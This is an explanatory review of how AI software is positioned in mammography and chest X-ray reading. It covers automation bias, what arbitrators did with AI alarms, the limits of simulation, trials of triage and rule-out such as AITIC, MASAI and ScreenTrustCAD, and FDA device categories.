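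The veterinary radiologists ignored late advice, while the bowel radiologists benefited from it. One possible reason is that the veterinary radiologists had already answered yes or no to every finding, so accepting the AI's advice meant changing their answers. For the bowel radiologists, a mark on a polyp they had never noticed didn't contradict any earlier decision. Neither study tested this explanation.

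Direct comparisons of reading order are still scarce. The 2025 experiment *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* required nine readers to look at the AI's marks before the original brain scan, but compared this only with reading without AI. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists in MASAI, the Swedish allocation trial, read each mammogram first without marks and then with any marks the software had made. A clinic that displays the marks from the start uses a different arrangement from the one that produced MASAI's good results.

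The AI can also do the first reading and leave the final decision to a person. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists did second readings after seeing marks from a first reader, chosen at random to be either an AI or another radiologist. Final accuracy was 80.8 percent after an AI reading and 85.0 percent after a radiologist's, mostly because the AI raised more false alarms.

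The second readers were better at removing false alarms than at finding missed cancers. Across AI and human first readers, they corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found the cancer in only 20 of the 52 readings (38%) where the first reader had missed it. A false mark shows the second reader where to look, but finding a missed cancer requires searching the whole image again. A person who checks an AI's reading is therefore less likely to catch cancers the AI missed than a person who reads independently.

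### Following the AI when it is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured it in ten NHS mammogram readers, who read 60 cases unaided and again with Lunit's software six weeks later. The researchers chose many cases that the software got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy women it had flagged.

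On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the software. They also looked at slightly fewer points per second on those images. On the software's false alarms, however, their specificity rose from 21 percent unaided to 39 percent with the software.

An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests why. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked one normal mammogram when they read it unaided. When the software showed them three marks on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, only two of the ten did. A low score next to a suspicious area may have reassured them, which would help if the woman were healthy but could be dangerous if the area were cancer.

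This result changes the arithmetic in the earlier worked example. There, using the tool as a second reader raised the number of cancers found from 80 to 88, including 8 that the tool had missed. If the tool becomes a concurrent aid and the radiologist's success on its misses falls in the same proportion as in this experiment, the radiologist will find only about 4 of those 8. The programme will then find about 84 cancers, which halves the gain from using the tool.

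Wrong advice can have a larger effect than missing advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch's team in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

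These experiments show that AI can mislead readers, but not how often this happens in a clinic, because they included far more AI errors than a screening service would see. Sánchez points out that the evidence of harm comes from small or weak studies, while the evidence of benefit comes mostly from large trials. In another eye-tracking study, described in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA (2025)), AI support improved radiologists' accuracy and helped them spend more of their attention on suspicious areas. The errors in the earlier experiments and the improvement in this one could both come from readers looking where the software points, which helps only when it points at the cancer.

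Readers do not always defer to a machine. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, and found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. Telling second readers whether the first reader was a person or an AI raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6 to 19.1 percent. But this scepticism also had a downside, as second readers dismissed 13 correct cancer flags, all from the AI.

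Training may not be enough to prevent misplaced trust. Sánchez also describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received a language model's suggestions with deliberate errors added reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

### Why automation bias helps one reader and hurts several

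Whether following the AI does harm depends on what the AI replaces. Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues examined this in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction for population mammographic screening*. They used 149,105 screening episodes from Victoria, Australia, which uses double reading with arbitration, to simulate five pathways with their own AI model. In the four pathways that kept human readers, they varied how people responded to the AI.

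In cases where a human and the AI disagreed, Frazer and colleagues switched up to half of the human decisions to match the AI. In the helpful version they did this only where the AI was right, and in the harmful version only where it was wrong. In the neutral version, which modelled automation bias, they switched decisions regardless of who was right.

| Pathway | Sensitivity if the AI does not influence readers | Effect of neutral automation bias |
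|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75.0% | none, since nobody reads |
| One reader with the AI as an aid | 67.3% | rises towards 75.0% |
| AI replaces the second reader | 82.3% | falls towards 75.0% |
| AI clears low scores and recalls high ones, double reading for the rest | 81.7% | falls towards 75.0% |
| Allocation, with one reader for low scores and double reading for high ones | 77.2% | changes little |

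The existing double reading had a sensitivity of 79.8 percent. Specificity was close to 96 percent in every row.

The extreme case, in which people always agree with the AI, explains the pattern. Human judgment would then add nothing, and the pathway would perform about as well as the AI alone. A pathway with a single reader would improve, because the AI was better than the average radiologist. But a pathway with several readers would get worse, because their advantage comes from catching different cancers, and readers who copy the AI also miss the cancers it misses.

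The arbitrator's job makes this worse. In the historical data, third readers recalled 97.5 percent of the cancers that reached them but had a specificity of only 56.3 percent. The AI's threshold gave it the opposite profile, with few false alarms but more missed cancers. The main loss when an arbitrator defers to the AI is therefore cancers that the arbitrator would have recalled.

The effect of the AI's influence depends on how many people see its output. In reader replacement, only the arbitrator sees it, and the arbitrator had to switch to the AI's side in roughly 30 percent of disagreements before sensitivity fell below that of ordinary double reading. In allocation, every reader sees it, and sensitivity ranged from about 73 percent with the strongest harmful influence to about 83 percent with the strongest helpful influence. Allocation matched ordinary double reading only if the AI corrected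 about 15 percent of disagreements.

Real readers may not fit any of the three versions. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers followed the software when it failed to mark a cancer but resisted many of its false alarms. Frazer and colleagues also tested the influence at only one threshold and did not model how readers might respond to the score itself. Their percentages are best read as a guide to which pathways are fragile.

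### How much cancer readers expect to find

Readers are more likely to miss targets they rarely see. In North America, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, whereas half of the images in a typical laboratory search task contain a target. AI triage changes how often readers see a target, even if nobody sees the scores, because it determines which scans go on which list.

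A radiologist who moves from a mixed list to only high-scoring or only low-scoring episodes is doing a rather different job, because the proportion with cancer can change greatly. In the data from Victoria, about 9 in every 1,000 screening episodes involved a cancer, including interval cancers. The highest-scoring tenth contained 81.8 percent of these cancers, or about 73 per 1,000 episodes, compared with fewer than 2 per 1,000 in the rest.

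*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports a test of this effect on radiologists at work. The researchers slipped test mammograms into the normal workload of a 14-radiologist practice, so that cancer stayed rare, at about 1 percent of cases. Six of the radiologists also read test cases in a laboratory, where cancer was common. Radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory. None of them reported noticing the inserted cases, so suspicion probably doesn't explain the result. However, clinics also differ from laboratories in time pressure and interruptions.

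Readers who see cancer more often do not necessarily get better at recognising it. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, researchers added fake targets to a search task that simulated breast screening. Participants found more of the targets, but mostly because they had become readier to say that one was there. In one experiment, their false alarm rate almost tripled, to 20 percent.

For rule-out, this suggests that the usual simulation may underestimate both cancer detection and recalls, because radiologists reading a list with more cancer may well catch some that they used to miss and also recall more healthy women. For allocation, the simulation may overestimate both among low-scoring scans, because their only reader has good reason to expect no cancer.

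Studies of AI-sorted work provide some evidence, but they don't isolate the effect of expectation. Radiologists in PRAIM spent less time on scans tagged "normal", which could reflect the tag, the low frequency of cancer or easier images. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 while false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 percent. In MASAI's first analysis, false positives were 1.5 percent with and without AI.

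If suspicious lists had made radiologists far more willing to recall healthy women, false positives would probably have risen in both countries. But the software's marks may have offset the effect, and Denmark's figures compare different periods. A cleaner experiment would hide the scores and change only the mix of cases. Frazer and colleagues left the effect of case mix on radiologists out of their simulation and list this as a limitation.

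### What arbitrators did with the AI's alarms

Simulations of reader replacement, such as the Danish one by Elhakim and colleagues, relied on guesses about what arbitrators would decide when the human and the AI disagreed. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) asked real arbitrators to make those decisions in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

The study used the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, mostly from 2016. It excluded about 9 percent, nearly all because the AI could not process their images, which left 45,602 women. One arm used the original decisions of both human readers. The other kept the first human reader and replaced the second with Google's software, which had performed better on its own than the first reader. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other also sent every recall on which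 both readers agreed.

Eighteen radiologists and four specialist radiographers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases. They looked at each woman's current and earlier mammograms before seeing the first reader's notes and the AI's marks, which came without scores. Only one of the 22 had used AI before. The researchers followed the women's records for 39 months and counted 723 cancers. The original screening found 352 of them, 136 were interval cancers, and the next routine screen found 235.

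| | Two human readers | One human and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to arbitration | 3,449 | 5,283 |
| All cancers flagged, before and after arbitration | 55.7%, 48.0% | 65.4%, 49.2% |
| Screen-detected cancers | 100%, 92.6% | 99.1%, 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4%, 5.9% | 32.4%, 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers | 12.8%, 5.5% | 34.0%, 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3%, 96.5% | 88.2%, 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the arm with the AI had flagged about 70 more cancers than the arm with two humans. After arbitration, the lead fell to about 9 cancers, or 1.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2). The AI still met the study's target of being no more than five points worse than a human second reader, but it did not lead to earlier detection overall.

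The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 cancers that it had correctly flagged. Eighty of these were interval or next-round cancers, which screening had originally missed. The AI had flagged roughly 105 such cancers, so the arbitrators rejected about three-quarters of its chances to find a cancer early. They overruled its false alarms at about the same rate (2,307 of 3,124, or 74 percent).

Distrust does not explain all of this. Warren and colleagues knew the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of those 84, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had little reason to recall the woman based on its marks. It had marked only the cancer in 24 and the cancer along with other areas in another 20. Some of the cancers may also have been too faint for anyone to act on.

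The arbitrators also had information that the AI lacked. Three-quarters of the women in the 93 cases had an earlier mammogram, compared with about half of the women in all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. The software did not use earlier images, but to a person, an area that hasn't changed in three years looks less worrying. That judgment is normally sensible, but it may lead people to reject an early warning about a slow-growing cancer.

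The extra disagreements also took time. Arbitrations rose by 142 percent at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22 percent at the one that arbitrated every recall. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time still fell by 36 percent at the first centre and 44 percent at the second. The same software in the same position can therefore create very different amounts of extra work, depending on the local rule for which cases go to arbitration.

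Since these decisions could not affect any patient, arbitrators might behave differently in a real clinic. Evidence from the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm suggests that they discount AI alarms there too. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, radiologists recalled 4.6 percent of women flagged only by the AI and 14.2 percent of those flagged by only one radiologist. Among the women recalled, 22 percent of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4 percent of those flagged by only one radiologist.

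Multiplying these figures gives about 10 diagnosed cancers per 1,000 AI-only alarms and 5 per 1,000 alarms from a single radiologist. The AI-only alarms were therefore about twice as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis, even though radiologists acted on them a third as often. The radiologists may still have been right not to recall more of these women, because they may have picked out the most obvious cancers and correctly dismissed the other alarms. The women they didn't recall had no further tests, so whether those decisions were right depends on how many of these women later developed interval cancers.

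### What simulations can and cannot establish

The same version of Google's software has been tested both in simulation and with real arbitrators. When Kelly and colleagues simulated it as a replacement for the second reader, cancer detection rose by 17.7 percent. With real arbitrators, Warren and colleagues found that detection rose from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, an increase of under 3 percent that could be due to chance. Kelly and colleagues used five screening services and Warren and colleagues used two, so the arbitrators do not explain the whole gap, but the sample alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

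A simulation is reliable for anything that depends only on existing readings and the software's output. Warren and colleagues could have calculated without any arbitrators that the AI arm would flag 65.4 percent of cancers and send 5,283 cases to arbitration. That percentage is also the most the arm could detect after arbitration, because arbitrators who review only flagged scans cannot recall a woman whom neither the first reader nor the AI flagged.

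Outcomes below that ceiling are much harder to simulate, even with good historical data. In the arm with two human readers, arbitrators recalled about 21 of the 51 interval and next-round cancers that at least one reader had flagged. Applying that rate to the 124 that the first reader or the AI had flagged would predict 51 recalls, but the arbitrators made only 31. The simulation would have put the AI arm ahead by about 29 cancers instead of 9, even though it used real decisions by the same arbitrators about the same kinds of cancer.

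Warren and colleagues did not remove every such assumption either. Their first readings came from people who expected a colleague to read the same scan. Those readers might have taken more or less care if they had known the second reader was an AI, and archived readings can't show which.

Simulations are more useful for estimating how much human behaviour would have to change before a workflow stopped being worthwhile. Frazer and colleagues' figures of 30 percent for reader replacement and 15 percent for allocation are estimates of this kind. They apply to one AI model in one Australian programme, but another service could calculate equivalent figures from its own readings. It could then run a pilot that records each disagreement, the decision before and after people saw the AI's output, and whether the woman had cancer. Data on interval cancers would take years to collect.

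## Trials that tested triage and rule-out directly

Researchers can avoid most of these assumptions by testing a tool in its new position, on current patients, with radiologists whose decisions affect care. Several teams have done this for mammography. Their results apply to another clinic only if it uses the software for the same decision, with the same human review afterward.

### Clearing scans without a human reading in Córdoba

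The most direct test of rule-out is AITIC, a trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot at Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba, Spain. Her programme had already used AI in a safer position, as support for ordinary double reading. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) covers a year of that screening, from March 2021 to March 2022. Because two people still read every scan, the results could not show what would happen if nobody read the low-scoring ones. AITIC, which began in March 2022, was designed to test this.

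The trial ran until January 2024 and included 31,301 women. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) describes two reading strategies that the researchers applied in parallel to every woman's scan. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each scan independently. In the AI strategy, scans that Transpara classified as low risk counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

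| | Standard double reading | AI strategy | Relative change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 | +15.2% (6.6 to 24.4) |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% | +14.8% (9.0 to 20.6) |
| Radiologists' workload | | | −63.6% |

The researchers used non-inferiority tests, which check that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Recalls failed this test, according to the trial's abstract. Even the lower end of the confidence interval is a 9 percent increase in recalls. Allegretto incorrectly states that recalls passed in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the news report that gives the recall percentages above.

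The AI strategy found about 30 more cancers than standard reading and recalled about 220 more women, so roughly one extra recall in seven led to a cancer diagnosis. The proportion under standard reading was almost the same, at about 13 percent, so the extra recalls were no more wasteful than ordinary ones. A programme short of staff for follow-up tests would still have to find the capacity for them.

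Rule-out can only reduce the number of cancers detected and patients recalled, so both increases must have come from the roughly one-third of scans that radiologists still read. The radiologists may have benefited from the AI support, from reading a set of scans in which cancer was more common, or from both. A clinic that copied only the rule-out part of the strategy would probably detect slightly fewer cancers, or at best the same number, rather than 15 percent more.

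The overall figures also combine two kinds of imaging with different results. On standard two-dimensional mammograms, the AI strategy cut workload by 62.1 percent, found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. On tomosynthesis, which takes images of the breast in thin slices, it cut workload by 65.5 percent while detection and recalls stayed stable. A programme that uses tomosynthesis therefore has evidence that the strategy saves work, but not that it finds more cancers. The tomosynthesis subgroup is also smaller than the whole trial, so a modest loss in detection could have gone unnoticed. Allegretto reports that the researchers want more studies of AI on tomosynthesis.

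### What the parallel double reading protected

In AITIC, two radiologists did the standard reading for every woman, including those whose scans the software had cleared, so they could still find a visible cancer that the software had missed. This made it ethically much easier to test rule-out on a large scale. It also let the researchers observe net misses directly, by counting the cancers that standard reading found among the cleared scans.

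Because of the same safeguard, nobody in the trial experienced rule-out as it would work in routine use. Suppose the software clears a woman who has a small cancer, and the radiologists in the standard strategy catch it. This counts as a miss for the AI strategy, but the woman gets treatment, so nobody learns whether the tumour would have grown large during the delay. If the radiologists also miss the cancer and it appears a year later, it counts as an interval cancer for both strategies.

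A paired trial therefore can't compare interval cancer rates between strategies in the ordinary way. Dembrower and colleagues name this as the main limitation of ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm trial, which also applied several reading strategies to the same women. Following the women the software cleared in AITIC would still reveal cancers that both strategies missed. But those women also had a double reading, so their interval cancer rate would be lower than if the software's decision had been final.

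AITIC also leaves open what happens in later years, when scores may drift and there is no standard reading to reveal the drift. Allegretto quotes the researchers calling for more work on the legal and safety questions of leaving scans unread. Their result is a good reason to take rule-out seriously and probably justifies a carefully monitored pilot, but it does not show that a programme could stop human reading and expect the same outcomes.

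### One radiologist or two in MASAI

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Each woman had only one of the two strategies, so the trial could compare interval cancers between the groups. In the AI group, Transpara sent scans that scored 10 to two radiologists and the rest to one.

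In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read, so the same people read scans from both groups. They could see the AI's risk score for every scan in the AI group. The software put a special flag on roughly the riskiest 1 percent, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

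The MASAI researchers wanted the risk scores to influence radiologists. They expected fewer false alarms on scans marked low risk and fewer missed cancers on scans marked high risk. The trial therefore tested a set of rules for reading scans as well as the software.

The screening results in the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The interval-cancer results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the trial's final report in The Lancet.

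| | AI-supported | Standard double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

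The interval cancer rate was the trial's primary outcome. The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20 percent more interval cancers in the AI group. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18 percent more, so the AI strategy narrowly passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12 percent reduction in later diagnoses. That is the best single estimate, but the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more (p = 0.41). The trial showed that halving the readings for most mammograms did not cause a large increase in interval cancers, but not that AI prevents them.

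The rise in sensitivity from 73.8 to 80.5 percent also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 338 of 420 known cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same amount of cancer, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more cases in the AI group. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers.

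Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have turned up at the next screen, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that 53 of the 76 were invasive, mostly small and without spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, about half of them high grade. This is encouraging because low-grade in situ cancers are the most likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds should show how many of the extra cancers were simply found earlier in the AI group.

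Of the trials discussed here, MASAI has the strongest design for judging long-term safety, but randomisation makes its estimate of the detection ratio less precise. The confidence interval is more than twice as wide as AITIC's, although MASAI included over three times as many women. AITIC tested both strategies on the same cancers, so chance differences between two groups of women could not affect the comparison.

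### Why MASAI does not validate rule-out

Gommers, quoted by ecancer, said the trial does not support replacing healthcare professionals, because the method still needs at least one radiologist per scan.

The trial's numbers appear to support removing that radiologist. In the safety analysis by Lång and colleagues, which covered the first 80,000 women, 30,464 of the 39,996 scans in the AI group scored between 1 and 7. Radiologists found six cancers among them, or about one for every 5,000 readings. If nobody had read those scans, human readings would have fallen from about 46,000 to 16,000, and screening would have found 238 cancers instead of 244, which is still more than the 203 found in the control group.

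The six cancers are a useful but probably low estimate, because a single radiologist found them, with no marks on the image and a low score on the screen. Two radiologists who did not know the score might have found more. The comparison with the control group also does not show that some women would gain while others would lose. The programme would still find more cancers overall than before, but six women whose cancers a radiologist had caught would get a normal result.

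The reading radiologist also responded to symptoms that women reported, which the software could not do. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 of the 440 recalls followed reported symptoms such as a lump. Swedish practice is to recall a woman with symptoms if her mammogram can't safely be called normal. A rule-out programme would need another way to identify these women before it sent out their results. Dembrower and colleagues similarly think that AI should not read mammograms alone unless somebody or something takes account of symptoms and earlier mammograms.

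A German study gives a better idea of what two unaided radiologists find on low-scoring scans. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 women without seeing any AI output. Transpara then scored the scans as an extra reader, using what the manufacturer described as the same algorithm as in MASAI. Scans that scored 10 went to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had called them normal.

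The software was tested as a second reader. In that position, it added 10 cancer diagnoses to the 105 that came from the radiologists' readings, raising detection by 9.5 percent. It also led to 861 more scans for the consensus meeting and 149 more recalls.

Radiologists found 13 cancers for which the software gave a score below 10 or flagged only the wrong breast. Four scored 7 or lower, the range that MASAI classed as low risk. Clearing those scans would have missed 4 of the 105 cancers (3.8 percent), compared with 6 of 244 (2.5 percent) in MASAI. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

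The types of cancer the software would have cleared are more worrying than the number. Three of the four were triple-negative, an aggressive form that often grows quickly, and all three had high rates of cell division. All nine invasive cancers that only the software found belonged to a less aggressive group. A programme that used the software both to flag possible cancers and to clear low scores would have found more cancers in total, but it would have missed some fast-growing ones while finding more slow-growing ones. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but they are a good reason to report which types of cancer a rule-out tool clears as well as how many.

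More ordinary limits also affect how widely MASAI's results apply. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) quotes Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, who praised the trial but noted that it took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening. Lång, who led the MASAI trial, said it is easy to start because a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. That is true of the installation, but the trial's results also came from separate reading lists, experience requirements and instructions for the highest-risk scans, so a region that leaves these out is not using the workflow that MASAI tested.

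### Replacing one radiologist in Stockholm

ScreenTrustCAD tested replacing one of two radiologists with AI software. Two radiologists and Lunit's software each read every scan independently before the flagged scans went to discussion. This let the researchers work out what each combination of readers would have found. In the main comparison, one radiologist plus the software found 261 cancers, and two radiologists found 250.

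The software and one radiologist flagged 21 percent more scans than two radiologists did, but discussion of the flagged scans brought recalls down to 4 percent below the level with two radiologists. This result therefore supports replacing one radiologist with the software only where people discuss flagged scans before recalling patients.

Dembrower and colleagues also evaluated the software as the only initial reader. It flagged 3,162 scans, so no human would have read the other 94 percent. Despite the name "single reading by AI", this workflow is a form of rule-out, because radiologists still discuss the flagged scans before anyone is recalled. The workflow found 246 cancers, close to the 250 found by two radiologists, and cut recalls from 1,629 to 861.

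The figures for this workflow are less certain than those for reader replacement. In the live discussions, radiologists knew whether their colleagues had flagged the scan, and at least one colleague had flagged 227 of the 246 cancers. If the software were the only initial reader, the radiologists in the discussion would not have this information. They might dismiss some cancers that they recalled in the trial, or they might take the software's flags more seriously because no colleague had already passed the scan as normal. Dembrower and colleagues think radiologists in the trial discounted the software's flags when colleagues had passed the scan, which would mean that the trial underestimated the software.

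Karolinska Institutet's *More cases of breast cancer can be found* (2023) reports that the hospital changed its practice after the trial, and that an "AI-supported radiologist" has assessed its screening mammograms since June 2023. The trial supports this change if the radiologist reads each scan before seeing the AI's result. If the AI's marks are visible from the start, the software is a concurrent aid to a single reader, and the two readings are no longer independent.

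### Routine use in the Capital Region of Denmark

The Capital Region of Denmark introduced allocation into routine screening in November 2021, after simulations with the region's own data but before any of these trials had reported. Ilse Vejborg, who heads the screening programme, describes two of the simulations in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026). Both used the original double readings of 114,421 women.

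*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared 60,751 women screened without AI, in the year or so before a screening programme introduced it, with 58,246 screened in the year after. At first, one radiologist read scans that the AI scored 5 or lower. In May 2022 the programme raised this limit to 7. Two radiologists read the remaining scans with AI support. The number of readings fell by a third, and recalls fell from 3.1 to 2.5 percent while cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000.

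Starting with a cautious limit and raising it later was sensible, since a person still read every low-scoring scan and could spot a problem. University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital* reports that at least one experienced breast radiologist assesses every examination and that radiologists always make the final decision. Denmark's experience therefore supports using AI at the same position in the workflow as in MASAI.

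The Danish results are weaker evidence because the two groups attended at different times. The women screened with AI had also waited about five months longer since their previous screen, which gives cancers more time to grow and would raise detection even if the software had no effect. The longer wait doesn't explain why false alarms fell, so the software or the new reading rules probably helped. The results are mainly useful for showing that allocation can work in a busy public programme outside a trial.

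### Reporting normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

Rule-out is closer to routine authorisation for chest X-rays than for mammograms. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which writes the final report for a chest X-ray when it finds no abnormality with high confidence. All other X-rays go to a radiologist. ChestLink is intended for autonomous reporting, so a hospital that uses it this way is not moving it to a new position in the workflow.

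In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Louis Plesner and colleagues independently tested ChestLink on consecutive X-rays from 1,529 adults at four hospitals around Copenhagen. Three chest radiologists decided what each image showed. The software sent 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1 percent) to a radiologist, including all but one of the 617 with critical findings. The original radiology reports had identified 72 percent of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5 percent of the critical ones.

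That comparison slightly favors the software, because a radiologist writing for a colleague may leave out a harmless or already known finding, which the researchers would then count as a miss. Such omissions are less likely to explain the result for critical findings, which suggests that the software was at least as safe as ordinary reporting on the X-rays it cleared.

The software cleared 130 X-rays, of which 120 were normal and 10 (about 8 percent) had some abnormality. Those 120 made up 28 percent of the 429 normal X-rays but only 8 percent of all the X-rays, because most of these hospital patients had something abnormal on their X-ray. A clinic with healthier patients could expect to save more work, and a much lower share of its cleared X-rays would be abnormal.

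Both Danish chest studies tested the right decision and compared the software with radiologists' reports. But they used old X-rays, so no patient went home because of the software's output. The studies are good evidence of accuracy in the new position, but they don't show whether treatment would be delayed or how doctors behave when they receive a report that no radiologist has seen.

Autonomous reporting remains uncommon. Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026), in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, write that nobody has yet deployed it on the scale that Agten, a radiologist, predicts for 2035. (Beger leads AI advocacy at GE HealthCare, which sells imaging equipment, so the group has no obvious reason to play down what AI is doing.)

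They describe several obstacles that have little to do with accuracy. Liability for AI-written reports is unsettled, and some people who commented on their predictions argued that European law would have to change before software could report on a large scale without a radiologist's sign-off. Most radiology departments also lack the staff to keep checking how their AI performs. This matters most for rule-out, because no one reads the cleared images. Trainees learn what normal looks like by reading thousands of normal scans, which the software would take away. If that skill fades, the department loses the people who could take over when the software fails.

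### Which position each study supports

Averaging these studies would hide their most important differences. The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which detection was 13.8 percent higher when AI helped single readers. The pooled detection ratio was 1.13 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55), but the review advises against using this figure because the three studies addressed different questions. Although each study found detection at least as good as standard reading, the pooled interval is wide enough to include a substantial loss.

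The table lists what each study can support on its own.

| Study | What the software decided | Who read the lowest-scoring scans | Position supported | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITIC | Which scans nobody reads in the AI strategy | Nobody in the AI strategy, two radiologists in the parallel one | Rule-out, combined with AI support for the remaining scans | Outcomes once the parallel reading stops; higher recalls |
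| MASAI | Whether one or two radiologists read | One radiologist | Allocation, with scores and marks visible | Rule-out |
| ScreenTrustCAD, main comparison | One of the two initial votes | One radiologist | Reader replacement, with discussion of flagged scans | Interval cancers |
| ScreenTrustCAD, software as only initial reader | Which scans people discuss | Nobody, as modelled from the trial data | Rule-out, provisionally | Discussions without colleagues' readings; interval cancers |
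| Lauritzen and colleagues | Whether one or two radiologists read | One radiologist | Allocation in routine use | Differences between the two periods |
| Lehnen and colleagues | Which extra scans people discuss | Two radiologists | Second reader | Cancers that everyone missed |
| Plesner's ChestLink study | Which chest X-rays count as normal | Nobody, as modelled on old X-rays | Accuracy of rule-out for clearly normal chest X-rays | Effects on patients |

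## How regulators tie evidence to a tool's role

A company that wants to sell imaging software in the United States has to state the tool's role before the FDA reviews its evidence. The FDA categorizes most of this software by what it does for the radiologist, and testing requirements differ between categories. Clearance in one category is weak evidence of how well the tool would work in another.

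### Four categories and their evidence

Most radiology AI reaches the American market through premarket notification, known as 510(k). The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This doesn't establish that the device improves anyone's health. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, only 3 of 1,357 cleared AI devices had been tested for their effect on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

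The eCFR, the official online edition of US federal regulations, defines four categories that matter here.

| Category | What the software does | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks areas that may be abnormal | Clinicians read better with it, usually in a reader study |
| Diagnosis | Assesses how suspicious a lesion is for cancer | Clinicians read better with it, plus standalone results |
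| Detection and diagnosis | Finds abnormalities and assesses them | Clinicians like the intended users read better with it, plus standalone accuracy |
| Triage and notification | Alerts clinicians to urgent scans | Effective triage, such as faster review of flagged scans, plus standalone accuracy |

The definitions also rule out some changes of position. Detection software "is not intended to be used for triage" or to replace a radiologist's review. Triage software may not point to a location in the original image, and it "does not remove cases from a reading queue". According to the FDA's product-code entry, triage software also gives no information from its image analysis beyond triage and notification. Ordinary care remains the default for every patient, so triage software is cleared on the assumption that somebody will read the scans it doesn't flag.

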